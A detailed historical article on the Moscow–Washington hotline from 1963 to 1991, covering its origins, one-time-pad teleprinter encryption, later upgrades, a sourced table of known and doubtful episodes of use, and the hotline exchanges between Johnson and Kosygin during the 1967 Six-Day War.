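# The Moscow–Washington Hotline, 1963–1991: How It Was Used and What It Achieved

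## What was the hotline, and why did the two governments build it?

The Moscow–Washington hotline was a dedicated, text-only link between the leaders of the Soviet Union and the United States. It opened on 30 August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Messages went at first by teleprinter, a typewriter that sends and receives over a telegraph line, and from the mid-1980s by fax as well. The link never included the red telephone shown on the president's desk in films and campaign advertisements. Its official name was the Direct Communications Link, and American technicians called it MOLINK, short for "Moscow link". The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* defines a hotline as a quick link between heads of state, meant to reduce the danger of accident, miscalculation or surprise attack.

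The two leaderships could already reach each other through the ordinary diplomatic channels of embassies, foreign ministries, ambassadors' meetings and missions at the United Nations. At times they also had a back channel, a confidential route outside the foreign ministries, such as the one Henry Kissinger later kept with the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin. But they had no route fast enough to stop a conflict from escalating, above all toward direct fighting between the superpowers.

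### Proposals before the crisis

In an essay on limited war published by 1957, Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued that enemies who want to keep a war limited must somehow agree on the limits. Because war makes talking harder, he thought keeping channels open was an obvious precaution. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) quotes the essay. Schelling proposed a line between the two superpowers in 1958, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history on the Electrospaces website. The year is less certain than his argument because that history was written much later. Also in 1958, Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, later the basis of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, featured a direct telephone line.

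Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, made the case to the public. In an open letter to President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, which This Day in Quotes dates to the issue of 20 March 1960, he asked for a direct telephone line to prevent an accidental war. He closed with the question "Must a world be lost for want of a telephone call?" The Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2022) lists both men among the early advocates. Neither had much success with officials. Soldiers and State Department diplomats reportedly disliked the idea of a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge.

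The idea of a hotline grew out of efforts to prevent surprise attack. In 1954 the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack and expressed concern about accidental war, according to the official American account printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline. Some histories say Moscow also suggested a direct line that year, but the official account does not support that claim. A conference of experts on surprise attack met in Geneva in 1958 but ended without conclusive results.

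In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government, and with the UN Secretary-General, in its draft disarmament treaty at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. In July the Soviet Union amended its own draft to include much the same measure. Hardly anyone disputed the communications measure, but each proposal was part of a plan for general and complete disarmament. Moscow would not separate its measures from the rest of its programme, so the talks stalled over the broader plans.

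### Six hours and twelve hours

The lack of a direct line between Washington and Moscow became a practical problem during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. An official diplomatic message typically took about six hours to deliver. The published figure of nearly twelve hours applies only to Khrushchev's first settlement offer of 26 October, which ran to some 3,000 words. Accounts differ on what that time covered. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* says Washington spent it receiving and decoding the letter, while Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* also includes translating and interpreting it. Maranzani (2013), in *In Case of Emergency*, puts the processing at more than twelve hours. That delay was probably exceptional, caused by the length of the enciphered text, and six hours is the better guide to an ordinary exchange.

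Because of the long delay, the White House did not have an answer ready when a second, harsher letter arrived, demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy and his advisers had to guess which letter represented Soviet policy. Kennedy chose to answer the first and ignore the second. Both leaders also sent messages through the public media, because broadcasts were faster than their own diplomats.

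The hotline's teleprinters managed 66 words a minute, so a 3,000-word letter would have taken about three quarters of an hour to arrive instead of twelve hours, though it would still have needed translating. A hotline would not have removed the contradiction between the two letters, but Kennedy could have asked about it at once.

On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper in Geneva proposing measures to reduce the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or "failure of communication". This time it offered the measures singly or as a group. The Soviet Union accepted the communications link on 5 April 1963. Miller, citing the memoir of Mason Willrich, who drafted the American negotiators' instructions, writes that the acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the Cuban missile crisis.

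### What the two governments agreed

Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The short text describes the link as "for use in time of emergency" but does not define an emergency. Each government agreed to keep the link working continuously on its own territory and to deliver promptly to its head of government any message from the other head of government. Neither government committed to using the line, answering messages, or being truthful in them.

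The Americans, at least, were deliberately vague about what counted as an emergency. In the December paper, American officials had argued against listing the occasions in advance. Their example was a military crisis that might directly threaten one of the two states and was moving too fast for normal consultation, but they added that using the link for other matters would not degrade it. This could be read narrowly or broadly, and during Jimmy Carter's presidency Moscow objected to the broad reading.

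An annex covered the equipment and how the two sides would pay for it. The main circuit was a telegraph cable running from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' service traffic and served as a backup if the cable failed, as it later did when a Danish bulldozer driver and, separately, a Finnish farmer cut it by accident. Each side gave the other four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet, free of charge. The United States paid to lease the cable as far as London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch between Moscow and Helsinki, and they split the cost of the section between London and Helsinki. Both sides had included the UN Secretary-General in their 1962 drafts, but he did not get a terminal.

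The White House (1963) announced the agreement as "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament". Kennedy had explained its purpose ten days earlier in a speech at American University: to avoid dangerous delays and misreadings of the other side's actions. He was concerned with what strategists call crisis stability, which is greater when neither side feels pressed to strike or escalate first. A government that can ask what a fleet movement means has less reason to assume the worst. Schelling thought the superpowers would also need to communicate once a war had begun, to keep it limited and, most of all, to stop a nuclear war that neither had intended.

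In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party complained that the Kennedy administration had opened a hotline to a sworn enemy before offering one to a proven friend.

### Why text

Gorkin had asked for a telephone, but the governments installed teleprinters. The memorandum contains no explanation for this, so the usual reasons come from later technical histories. Crypto Museum ranks the language barrier first. A written message gives the receiving side time for a proper translation, while a hurried interpreter on a telephone might get a phrase wrong. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* stresses deliberation, because a telephone call compels an immediate response and a leader under strain may give a bad one. Both also mention that engineers in 1963 could hardly encrypt speech well enough for heads of government, and that the later methods that could do so were national secrets neither side would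 share.

The technical obstacle alone would have ruled out a secure telephone in 1963. The other two reasons better explain why the hotline stayed a text link long after voice encryption had improved.

Each leader wrote in his own language, Russian from Moscow and English from Washington, and the receiving side translated the message. The sender therefore did not have to rely on his own staff's command of a foreign language, but he also never saw the translation his counterpart read.

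### The route of a message

Less is known for certain about the Soviet end of the hotline than the American end. Observers had expected the terminal to be in the Kremlin, but the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev once told American journalists that it was across Red Square, in the Communist Party headquarters. Civilians staffed the terminal. To send a message in the mid-1970s, one of them typed the Russian text on a Cyrillic teleprinter, which turned each character into five binary digits.

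The digits went into a cipher machine, the ETCRRM II, together with digits from a punched paper tape called the key. The machine compared them pair by pair and sent a 0 where they matched and a 1 where they differed. If the character was 10110 and the key was 01101, it sent 11011. In Washington, an identical machine with an identical tape repeated the operation. It compared 11011 with 01101 to get 10110 again, and the printer produced the original letter.

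The hotline encrypted its messages with a one-time pad. Someone who tapped the cable could learn only a message's length. Any text of that length could have produced the intercepted digits under some key, and because the key was random, the eavesdropper had no way to tell which text was sent. The encryption is unbreakable only if the key is truly random, stays secret and is used only once, so the operators destroyed the key tapes after use.

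The method suited two governments that distrusted each other. It used a commercial machine, which a Norwegian firm sold for about $1,000, so neither side had to show the other its own cipher technology. Each prepared the keys for the messages it would send and supplied the matching tapes to the other's terminal. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in History* calendar (2024) describes a stamp across the side of each paper roll to guard against copying. Anyone who unrolled the tape could not rewind it at exactly the same tension, so the stamp would come out distorted.

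There is a small dispute about how the tapes were delivered. According to Crypto Museum and *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the American embassy in Moscow handed American tapes to the Soviet terminal. Under the annex to the memorandum, tapes for the Moscow terminal were instead to pass through the Soviet embassy in Washington. The annex establishes what the governments agreed, but their couriers may have done something different in practice.

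*Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), a U.S. Department of Defense paper for the president's national security adviser, describes the rest of the route. The message came out of a printer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The duty chief there, the Deputy Director for Operations, alerted the senior watch officer in the White House Situation Room while a translator began translating it. Official messages had taken about ten minutes to translate in the past. A copy then went to the Situation Room by secure facsimile or teletype, or by courier, and from there to the president. If the Russian text had warned of an imminent disaster, such as an accidental launch, the team would have telephoned the gist ahead of the translation.

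The White House had its own terminal by then. In the early years the line ended at the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, discovered this when the first Soviet crisis message arrived in June 1967, and he ordered a patch through to the White House.

Once the president approved an urgent message of two or three sentences to Moscow, the Pentagon could confirm its authenticity with the Situation Room and send it within five minutes. The Department of Defense admitted in 1977 that it did not know how messages got from the Moscow terminal to Brezhnev, though experience suggested that delivery was extremely fast.

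The operators tested the line every hour, Washington in the even hours and Moscow in the odd ones. Washington's first test message, on 30 August 1963, was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet. Moscow replied with a poetic description of the sunset over the city. (Crypto Museum gives 13 July as the opening date, but the American teleprinters were only leaving for Moscow that day, and the Soviet ones did not reach Washington until the second half of August.) In later tests, the Americans sent excerpts from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. The Americans avoided *Winnie the Pooh* in case the Soviets took the bear as an insult. The tests confirmed that the equipment worked and kept the crews familiar with each other. Because the tests generated so much traffic, the volume of messages is a poor measure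 of how often leaders used the line. Leaders used it rarely, and the exact count is uncertain.

### Later agreements

On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the American-supplied Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya II satellites. The circuits entered official service in January 1978, and the radio link through Tangier closed.

The two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents the same day. According to a summary by PNND, a parliamentarians' disarmament network, each side undertook to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, or of unidentified objects on its warning systems, if there was a risk of nuclear war. A 1976 protocol, attached to the Department of Defense paper, cut the sending time with prearranged codes. "ATOM 222", for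 instance, stood for a full text about unidentified objects on a missile-warning system, which both sides already had on file. Unlike the 1963 memorandum, the protocol also required a government that received such a query to reply urgently with the information it had.

In July 1984 the two sides agreed to add fax machines, which were far faster than teleprinters and could send maps and charts as well as text. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984) dates the start of service to 1986. The teleprinters shut down in 1988, the year separate Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers began to handle routine notifications.

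None of this was enough for Schelling's hardest case. Miller quotes the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the hotline could not have lasted long enough to connect the capitals throughout a nuclear exchange. It was meant for use before a nuclear war, and its record has to be judged on that period.

### Reassurance and signalling

Leaders used the line for reassurance and for signalling. Reassurance is meant to convince the other side that no attack or hostile step is intended. Signalling conveys resolve, urgency or intent, through the words or through the choice of channel and action. President Lyndon Johnson offered reassurance during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, when he wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States was also trying to restrain Israel and wanted a ceasefire. An example of signalling is the hotline message that Kissinger and his aide Alexander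 Haig drafted during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. Its purpose, Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, was "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

By 1977 the Department of Defense could report from experience that a hotline message got the General Secretary's immediate attention. A president who used the hotline instead of an ambassador therefore conveyed urgency before anyone in Moscow had read the message, even if it was meant to calm.

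## How often was it used between 1963 and 1991, and how do we know?

Between 1963 and 1991, the two leaderships used the hotline in at least nine episodes and sent each other at least 38 messages. An episode is a single crisis or subject discussed in one or more messages. Half of the 38 messages were sent during the Six-Day War in June 1967. Secondary accounts report eight more episodes on much weaker evidence, and published totals differ considerably.

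Most of the academic work comes from two political scientists, Eszter and Agnes Simon. Their article *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017) calls that war the first of 11 known Cold War episodes of hotline use but does not name the other ten. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (2024) lists six episodes under Jimmy Carter alone. *Will Moscow-Washington nuclear hotline be put into use again?*, which one of the two wrote for general readers in the weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, gives a higher figure of approximately 18 Cold War uses, also without a list. She cannot mean 18 messages, because more than that were sent during the 1967 war alone.

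Crypto Museum publishes a list with nine entries up to 1991. It omits most of Carter's episodes and includes several that the Simons never mention.

The table combines these claims. "Certain" means a historian or a participant identifies a particular exchange as hotline traffic. FRUS is *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's series of declassified documents.

| Date | Subject | Who wrote first | Messages | Are the texts public? | How sure is the attribution to the hotline? |
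|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 1963 | Assassination of President Kennedy | United States, reportedly | Unknown | None cited | Doubtful |
| 5–10 June 1967 | Six-Day War | Kosygin | 19, plus a retransmitted telegram | Yes, in FRUS | Certain |
| December 1968 | Progress of the Apollo 8 moon flight | Unknown | Unknown | None cited | Doubtful |
| December 1971 | War between India and Pakistan | Nixon | At least 1 | Kissinger describes the American message in his memoirs | Certain |
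| 23–27 October 1973 | Arab–Israeli (Yom Kippur) war | Brezhnev | 8 | At least 4 in FRUS | Certain |
| 1974 | Turkish invasion of Cyprus | Unknown | Unknown | None cited | Unconfirmed |
| 4 March 1977 | SALT II, the talks on limiting strategic arms | Carter | 1 | Yes, in FRUS | Certain |
| 5–6 October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Carter | 2 | Yes, in FRUS | Certain |
| 17–18 February 1979 | Chinese attack on Vietnam | Carter | 2 | Yes, in FRUS | Certain |
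| 25–27 September 1979 | Soviet brigade in Cuba | Carter | 2, perhaps 3 | Carter's at his presidential library, Brezhnev's in FRUS; the possible extra message is missing | Certain for 2 |
| 29 December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Carter | 2 | Yes, in FRUS | Certain |
| 3 December 1980, perhaps also 7 December | Possible Soviet intervention in Poland | Carter | 1, perhaps 2 | First at the Carter Library; second missing | Certain for 1 |
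| 1981 | Threat of a Soviet invasion of Poland | Unknown | Unknown | None cited | Unconfirmed; may be the 1980 episode |
| 1982 | Israeli invasion of Lebanon | Unknown | Unknown | None cited | Unconfirmed |
| 1984 | Stray Soviet missile | Moscow | At least 1 | None cited | Unconfirmed |
| 1986 | Gorbachev's handwritten letter to Reagan | Gorbachev | 1 | None cited | Plausible; two secondary accounts |
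| 1991 | Gulf War | Unknown | Unknown | None cited | Unconfirmed |

### Why the totals differ

The wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973 and Carter's six episodes make nine. If Simon and Simon counted all nine in 2017, two of their 11 remain unidentified, and more than two of the weaker entries in the table could account for them. The table has 17 rows, close to Simon's 18, but this is probably a coincidence. She is unlikely to have counted two of the rows, Kennedy's assassination and Apollo 8, because they contradict her earlier work.

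Crypto Museum's list omits Carter's exchanges on the arms talks, Lebanon in 1978, Vietnam and Cuba. It includes Afghanistan, and its 1981 entry on Poland may be his message of December 1980 under the wrong year. One likely reason for the omissions is that the papers were published late. The FRUS volume with most of Carter's exchanges appeared in 2013, and the one with Brezhnev's reply on Afghanistan in 2018. Anyone compiling a list before then depended on memoirs and newspapers. Most of Carter's subjects were also not the kind of superpower emergency people associate with a hotline, so a compiler had little reason to look for them.

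Comparisons of use also depend on whether we count episodes or messages. Carter was by far the heaviest user by number of episodes, but his four years produced about half as many messages as Johnson and Kosygin exchanged in six days.

Sources differ on the number of hotline messages even for June 1967, the best-documented episode. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, printed in FRUS, gives 20 messages between Johnson and Kosygin, while Simon and Simon give 19. The difference is a telegram from the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, which the Americans had already sent through ordinary diplomatic channels and repeated over the hotline on 5 June. It counts as hotline traffic but not as a message between the two leaders.

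For Carter the range is 10 to 12, and 10 is the safer number. Simon and Simon infer from circumstantial evidence that he wrote twice about Cuba and twice about Poland, but they could not find the extra texts in the open folders of the Carter Library. Some of the evidence on Cuba comes from Brezhnev, who told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, on 27 September 1979 that Carter had "once again" appealed over the hotline the night before. The only surviving American text is dated 25 September. A second message would explain the different dates, but so might the time difference, and "once again" could refer to earlier crises.

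### The claims about 1963 and 1968

According to Crypto Museum, the Americans first used the hotline on 22 November 1963, the day Kennedy was assassinated, but the museum doesn't name the sender or quote the message. The Office of the Historian, which has access to the government's files, calls Kosygin's message of 5 June 1967 the first substantive one since the line opened.

The word "substantive" still allows for minor messages. Besides the hourly tests, the line carried New Year's greetings once a year before 1967, according to *Hot Line*, a page on The Liberty Incident, a website about the Israeli attack on the USS *Liberty*. Operators at one end could have sent those at the other a short notice of the president's death in the same way. That would not be an exchange between leaders, and nobody has produced such a notice.

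There is also some circumstantial evidence against the claim. McNamara was already in office in November 1963, but he learned where the line ended only in June 1967. If the White House had used it on the day of the assassination, he would probably have found out then. This does not prove the claim false, since a great deal else was happening that day. But the only evidence for the claim is one line in a list, and the official account outweighs it.

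The Apollo 8 claim is weaker still. Some popular lists of hotline use include the progress of the flight, which took three astronauts around the moon in December 1968, but Crypto Museum's list does not. Simon and Simon write that nobody used the line again for four years after the June war, which would rule out 1968. However, they say this at the end of an article about 1967 and do not report searching the files for the following years, so their remark is limited evidence by itself. Still, no identified sender, text or archival record supports the claim. If news of the flight did go over the line, it was most likely operators' traffic, which, like the excerpts from Mark Twain, would not count as an episode.

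### Cyprus and the later entries

There is very little evidence that the hotline was used over Cyprus in 1974. Crypto Museum lists the Turkish invasion among the conflicts in which it was used, but does not say who wrote, when, or about what. *The Hot Line in the Cold War* (Simon and Simon, 2004) discusses the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973, Afghanistan, and the Polish crisis of 1980. It does not include Cyprus, but it covers selected cases and does not claim to be complete. Cyprus could be one of the two unidentified episodes in Simon and Simon's later count of 11.

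A hotline message about Cyprus is plausible, because two NATO members were close to war with each other there, but Moscow and Washington also had other ways to communicate. A message would have left a copy in Nixon's papers or, after his resignation on 9 August, in Gerald Ford's. Cyprus should not be counted until such a copy is found.

The list's entries for 1981 and 1982 have the same weakness, and Ronald Reagan's papers are the place to check them. For 1984, Simon writes that a message from Moscow kept Washington from misreading a Soviet missile that had gone astray over the Barents Sea. Her expertise gives the claim some weight, but she offers no document to support it.

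More evidence supports the claim that Gorbachev sent a letter over the line in 1986. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* and Simon both report it, and the new fax machines could transmit handwriting. One account says the letter was 13 pages long and the other says 15, so at least one was not based on the letter itself.

The Gulf War entry is uncertain for a different reason. From 1990 the two capitals also had a direct voice link, which by Crypto Museum's own account shared the hotline's satellites but was not part of the hotline. The presidents could easily have used that link for a conversation in early 1991, which a later writer could then easily have described as a hotline call.

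### What the archives hold

Miller (2024) calls public information about the hotline's role "uneven", and nearly all of it comes from American sources. The United States declassified Kosygin's first message in February 1996 and published the whole correspondence from the 1967 Six-Day War in FRUS in 2004. Even the Russian originals that scholars use, with the details of their transmission, are in the Johnson presidential library. In 2017, Simon and Simon still described the 1967 correspondence as the only set that scholars could readily consult.

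The Soviet messages survive because the Americans kept what they received, but records of how Moscow came to write them are mostly missing. The Politburo regularly filed its decisions but left out the details of the discussions behind them. Some papers may no longer exist. Soviet leaders also sometimes wrote documents with the future in mind, or to justify what they had already done. Simon and Simon therefore doubt that opening the Russian archives would settle the arguments about 1967. They assume that the Politburo composed most or all of Kosygin's messages, but they infer this from the fact that it met throughout the war.

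For most episodes, no Soviet source confirms the American attribution to the hotline. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, acknowledge that they often had to judge Soviet behaviour through Western sources. The Politburo transcript of September 1979 is an exception, because it records the Soviet leader naming the channel to his colleagues.

American files are good evidence for how many messages arrived, when they arrived and what they contained, but much poorer evidence for why Moscow chose the hotline on a given day or what effect Washington's messages had there.

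The easiest mistake in counting hotline messages is to include every urgent letter between the leaders. Simon and Simon found that Nixon and Brezhnev exchanged 30 messages in October 1973, but only eight went by hotline, five on 23 October and three on 26–27 October. The other 22 went through ordinary diplomatic channels. Ten of these were letters and twelve were oral messages, meaning texts that an envoy delivers on a leader's behalf. The most alarming Soviet message of the war, the threat of 24 October to intervene alone, was not sent by hotline. Counting all 30 messages would give nearly four times the true figure for that month.

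A heading or transmission record on the document, or a participant's account of how the message was sent, settles which channel was used. Urgency does not identify the channel, because by then the ordinary channels were faster than the hotline. The names of the correspondents do not identify it either, as Rusk's telegram of 1967 shows. The label on an archive folder may not help much. The Carter Library, for example, keeps the hotline message on Cuba in a folder of general Carter–Brezhnev correspondence.

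Hotline messages are easy to miscount, as the exchange on strategic arms in early 1977 shows. Brezhnev wrote Carter an angry letter, Carter answered on 4 March, and Brezhnev replied. Only Carter's letter went over the hotline, but FRUS prints the three one after another, and they read as a single correspondence.

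## What did the hotline do in the Six-Day War of June 1967?

The crisis had been building for more than three weeks before either leader used the hotline. On 12 May 1967 the Politburo passed Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the border of Syria, Moscow's most valued ally in the region. Two days later Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, expelled the UN peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula and moved his own troops in. On 23 May Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel regarded the closure as an act of war and attacked on 5 June.

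Simon and Simon list 14 direct contacts between the two superpowers from 18 May to 3 June, none of them over the hotline. They included letters, embassy meetings, talks at the United Nations and a conversation in Washington with a KGB officer. Kosygin wrote to Johnson on 27 May through ordinary diplomatic channels. He held Johnson responsible for restraining Israel and warned that the Soviet Union would help the victims of an Israeli attack. Johnson replied the next day, asking that the two governments work in parallel to prevent a war, but received no answer.

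Historians disagree about what Moscow wanted in those weeks, and this affects how they read the hotline messages. Traditionalists believe that the Soviet Union wanted peace, though some add that it blundered. Revisionists, above all Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez in *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007), believe that it set out to cause a confrontation and planned limited military support for the Arab states. In 2017 Simon and Simon took Moscow's failure to use the hotline before the war as evidence for the revisionist view, because a government trying to prevent a war should have used its fastest link to the other side.

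That inference is weak, because Johnson did not use the hotline either. Although he was the one pressing for joint action, he sent his appeal of 28 May through ordinary channels. The 1963 memorandum had left "emergency" undefined, and both men may have assumed that it meant fighting. Whatever the reason, the hotline played no part in the attempts to prevent the war.

Once the fighting started, the line carried 20 transmissions in six days.

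| Date | From Moscow | From Washington | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 1 | 2 | Outbreak of war; one American transmission repeated Rusk's letter to Gromyko |
| 6 June | 2 | 2 | Terms of a ceasefire; the charge that American aircraft had taken part |
| 7 June | 1 | 1 | Making the ceasefire hold |
| 8 June | 2 | 3 | Israeli non-compliance; the attack on the USS *Liberty* |
| 9 June | 0 | 0 | None |
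| 10 June | 3 | 3 | The Soviet threat over Syria; Israel's halt |

Kosygin's messages averaged 99 words in Russian, and the American messages averaged 167 in English. Times below are in Washington time unless marked as Moscow time, which was seven hours ahead.

### Kosygin's first message

Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, telephoned Johnson at 4:30 a.m. on 5 June to tell him that war had broken out. At 5:25, according to the State Department's *217. Editorial Note*, Rusk wrote to Gromyko that he was "astonished and dismayed" by the fighting and wanted the UN Security Council to end it quickly. Rusk sent the letter through ordinary channels.

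Kosygin's message followed at 7:47. It opened by asking when Johnson would be at the American end, which the Soviets had already asked more than once. Rostow recalled, in a memorandum reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, that he first heard from a colleague that "MOLINK was up". Johnson had not yet arrived when McNamara telephoned him at 7:57, and he promised to meet his advisers in the Situation Room in 15 to 20 minutes, according to the Johnson Library's page on the *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. While the Soviets waited, the Americans sent Rusk's letter again over the hotline, under the heading "Preliminary to President's arrival".

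Kosygin had written that the great powers had a duty to secure an immediate end to the fighting, and had asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel. Johnson's reply (FRUS, *159. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*) left at 8:57 and reached Moscow two minutes later. Johnson agreed, in nearly the same words, that the great powers had this duty, and asked Kosygin to support action in the Security Council, which was due to meet within the hour.

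The reply also caused a small embarrassment by addressing the Soviet premier as "Comrade". The State Department's *245. Memorandum of Conversation* records the 1968 recollections of Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was with Johnson in the Situation Room for much of the war. The American operators had asked their Moscow colleagues how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them, though he himself guessed what had happened. The text in FRUS begins "Dear Mr. Kosygin", so the change probably happened at the terminal.

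Simon and Simon have offered two explanations of why Kosygin wrote. In 2017 they argued that Moscow had planned the message before the war as a diversion, to buy time for the Arab armies, which it believed could win if nobody stopped the war early. Kosygin had already inspected the hotline equipment and remarked that he might need it soon. Soviet intelligence had given him a detailed forecast of when the war would start, and Soviet officials often drafted statements days ahead. His text mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. It was vague about what the Soviet Union would do for peace, and it contained nothing so urgent that it could not have gone through ordinary channels a few hours later. Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, at first received no new instructions, and that night he was told, in effect, to wait and see.

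In 2020 Simon and Simon read the same message as an urgent attempt to build trust in the exchange. They point out that, compared with the letter of 27 May, Kosygin had dropped the threats and accusations, described both countries as great powers, and taken up the parallel efforts that Johnson had proposed. They also cite Ginor and Remez on the "burning urgency" with which Kosygin and his colleagues approached the machine. Their account of the war no longer mentions the evidence of an earlier draft.

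The two readings can be reconciled, because a government can draft a message in advance and still mean it. The first reading rests mainly on the message's wording, and the second partly on the behaviour of the men who sent it. The omission of Syria and Jordan is good evidence for an early draft, although Simon and Simon concede that Moscow may not yet have known how far the war had spread. There is much less evidence that the message was a diversion. The Soviets kept asking for the president in person, which was unnecessary if the text was meant only to fill time.

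One of the 2017 arguments also depends on a doubtful time conversion. Simon and Simon note that the American embassy received Rusk's letter at 1:25 p.m. Moscow time and that Kosygin left the Politburo for the hotline at 2:00, too soon for the letter to have prompted him. But they convert Washington time to Moscow time by adding eight hours, when the difference in June was seven. If they converted the embassy's time the same way, the letter arrived an hour earlier than they think. That would have left time for Kosygin to see it, though nothing he wrote responds to it.

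### The charge against the American carriers

On the morning of 6 June, Cairo alleged that aircraft from American carriers had joined the attacks on Egypt. The Soviet press and radio were also accusing the United States of taking part. Crowds in several Arab cities attacked American missions.

Johnson raised this in a long message that left Washington at 10:21 a.m. (printed in FRUS as *175. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). He called the Egyptian charge "wholly false and obviously invented" and asked Kosygin to tell Cairo so, "since you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships had shadowed the carriers since 2 June, and the Sixth Fleet, the American fleet in the Mediterranean, noted in a telegram that these ships could confirm the carriers had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel.

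Moscow then asked the crews of its ships whether American planes had taken part. They reported that none had, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. Kosygin also rejected it in a meeting with the Egyptian ambassador, on the grounds that Soviet intelligence had noticed nothing unusual and Johnson had given his personal assurance.

The same complaint had achieved little through ordinary diplomatic channels. When John Guthrie, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, raised it that day with Vasili Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, Kuznetsov answered only that not everything in *Izvestia* was the government's position. Simon and Simon conclude that Moscow took the complaint more seriously because it came by hotline, and the order of events supports them. It is less clear that Johnson's message changed anyone's mind. They also report that Kosygin had never believed the Egyptian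 story. He seems to have needed a reason to check it formally and stop the newspapers from repeating it, and Johnson's personal denial gave him one.

Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported. The Americans therefore went on rebutting the charge at the UN and through their Moscow embassy, and Johnson complained over the hotline again on 7 June. By then seven Arab countries had broken off relations with Washington. A heavily censored memorandum of 8 June, reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library, indicates that Rostow got part of the answer elsewhere. It forwards a report that the Soviets were watching American and British forces closely and that their aircraft had not taken part. Kosygin would have settled the matter a day or two earlier if he had told Johnson what the ships had reported.

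### Waiting for instructions in New York

On 6 June, the leaders' hotline messages crossed the Atlantic in minutes, while the Soviet ambassador in New York waited hours for instructions.

At 9 p.m. on 5 June the American ambassador to the UN, Arthur Goldberg, gave his Soviet counterpart, Nikolai Fedorenko, a draft resolution calling for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal behind the armistice lines that had separated Israel from its neighbours before the war. The talks reached an impasse about an hour later, and Fedorenko asked for a break to consult Moscow. It was early morning there, and the Politburo had gone to bed at about three o'clock after deciding what Kosygin should write to Johnson.

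Kosygin's message was not sent until 5:34 a.m. Washington time, more than nine hours after the Politburo adjourned. In it, he asked for an immediate ceasefire and withdrawal behind the armistice lines, which was close to what Goldberg had already offered. Nobody has explained the delay. Simon and Simon suggest that Moscow may not have wanted to give the Americans the advantage of reading its position overnight. At noon in Moscow, Kuznetsov spoke to Guthrie as though the message had gone out the previous night, so even a deputy foreign minister did not know that it had not been sent.

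Johnson met his advisers from 6:40 to 8:54 a.m. and approved his reply at 10:03. In it, he denied that the United States was taking part in the war and set out the American negotiating position. He told Kosygin that the closure of the straits went against a commitment Eisenhower had made in 1957, and he quoted the key paragraph of Goldberg's draft. Moscow received the message at 10:43. Goldberg and Fedorenko had been meeting since 10:00, and Goldberg passed on the contents himself.

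Moscow took the rest of the day to act. Another deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semyonov, telephoned New York to say that new instructions were coming. He used an open line, which was extraordinary for the Soviet foreign ministry. Under the instructions, Fedorenko was to accept a ceasefire with withdrawal if he could get it, and otherwise a simple ceasefire, even over Arab objections. He settled for the simple ceasefire and confirmed Moscow's approval at 5:15 p.m.

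The delay probably cost the Soviet side the better resolution. Thompson thought that the Americans would have accepted the version with withdrawal, which they had offered that same morning. But the war was moving Israel's way, and at 4 p.m. Rostow sent Johnson a comment, quoted in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, that a simple ceasefire might now be best if the Israelis went fast enough. It would allow Washington to seek a permanent peace instead of a return to the old lines. When Fedorenko agreed to one, Johnson's advisers were elated and rather surprised. Some of them wondered whether he would get into trouble. (A withdrawal clause might not have changed much on the ground, given how long Israel took to honour the ceasefire.)

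Kosygin wrote again at 6:07 p.m., and the sources disagree about what he wanted. Simon and Simon say he was telling Johnson that Moscow accepted the agreement, which Johnson already knew. They suggest that Kosygin either assumed the Americans shared his communication problems or wanted to stress how much the agreement mattered to him. Thompson, who had the texts in front of him as he recalled the exchange, said that Fedorenko had agreed "to a resolution Kosygin now wanted to get away from".

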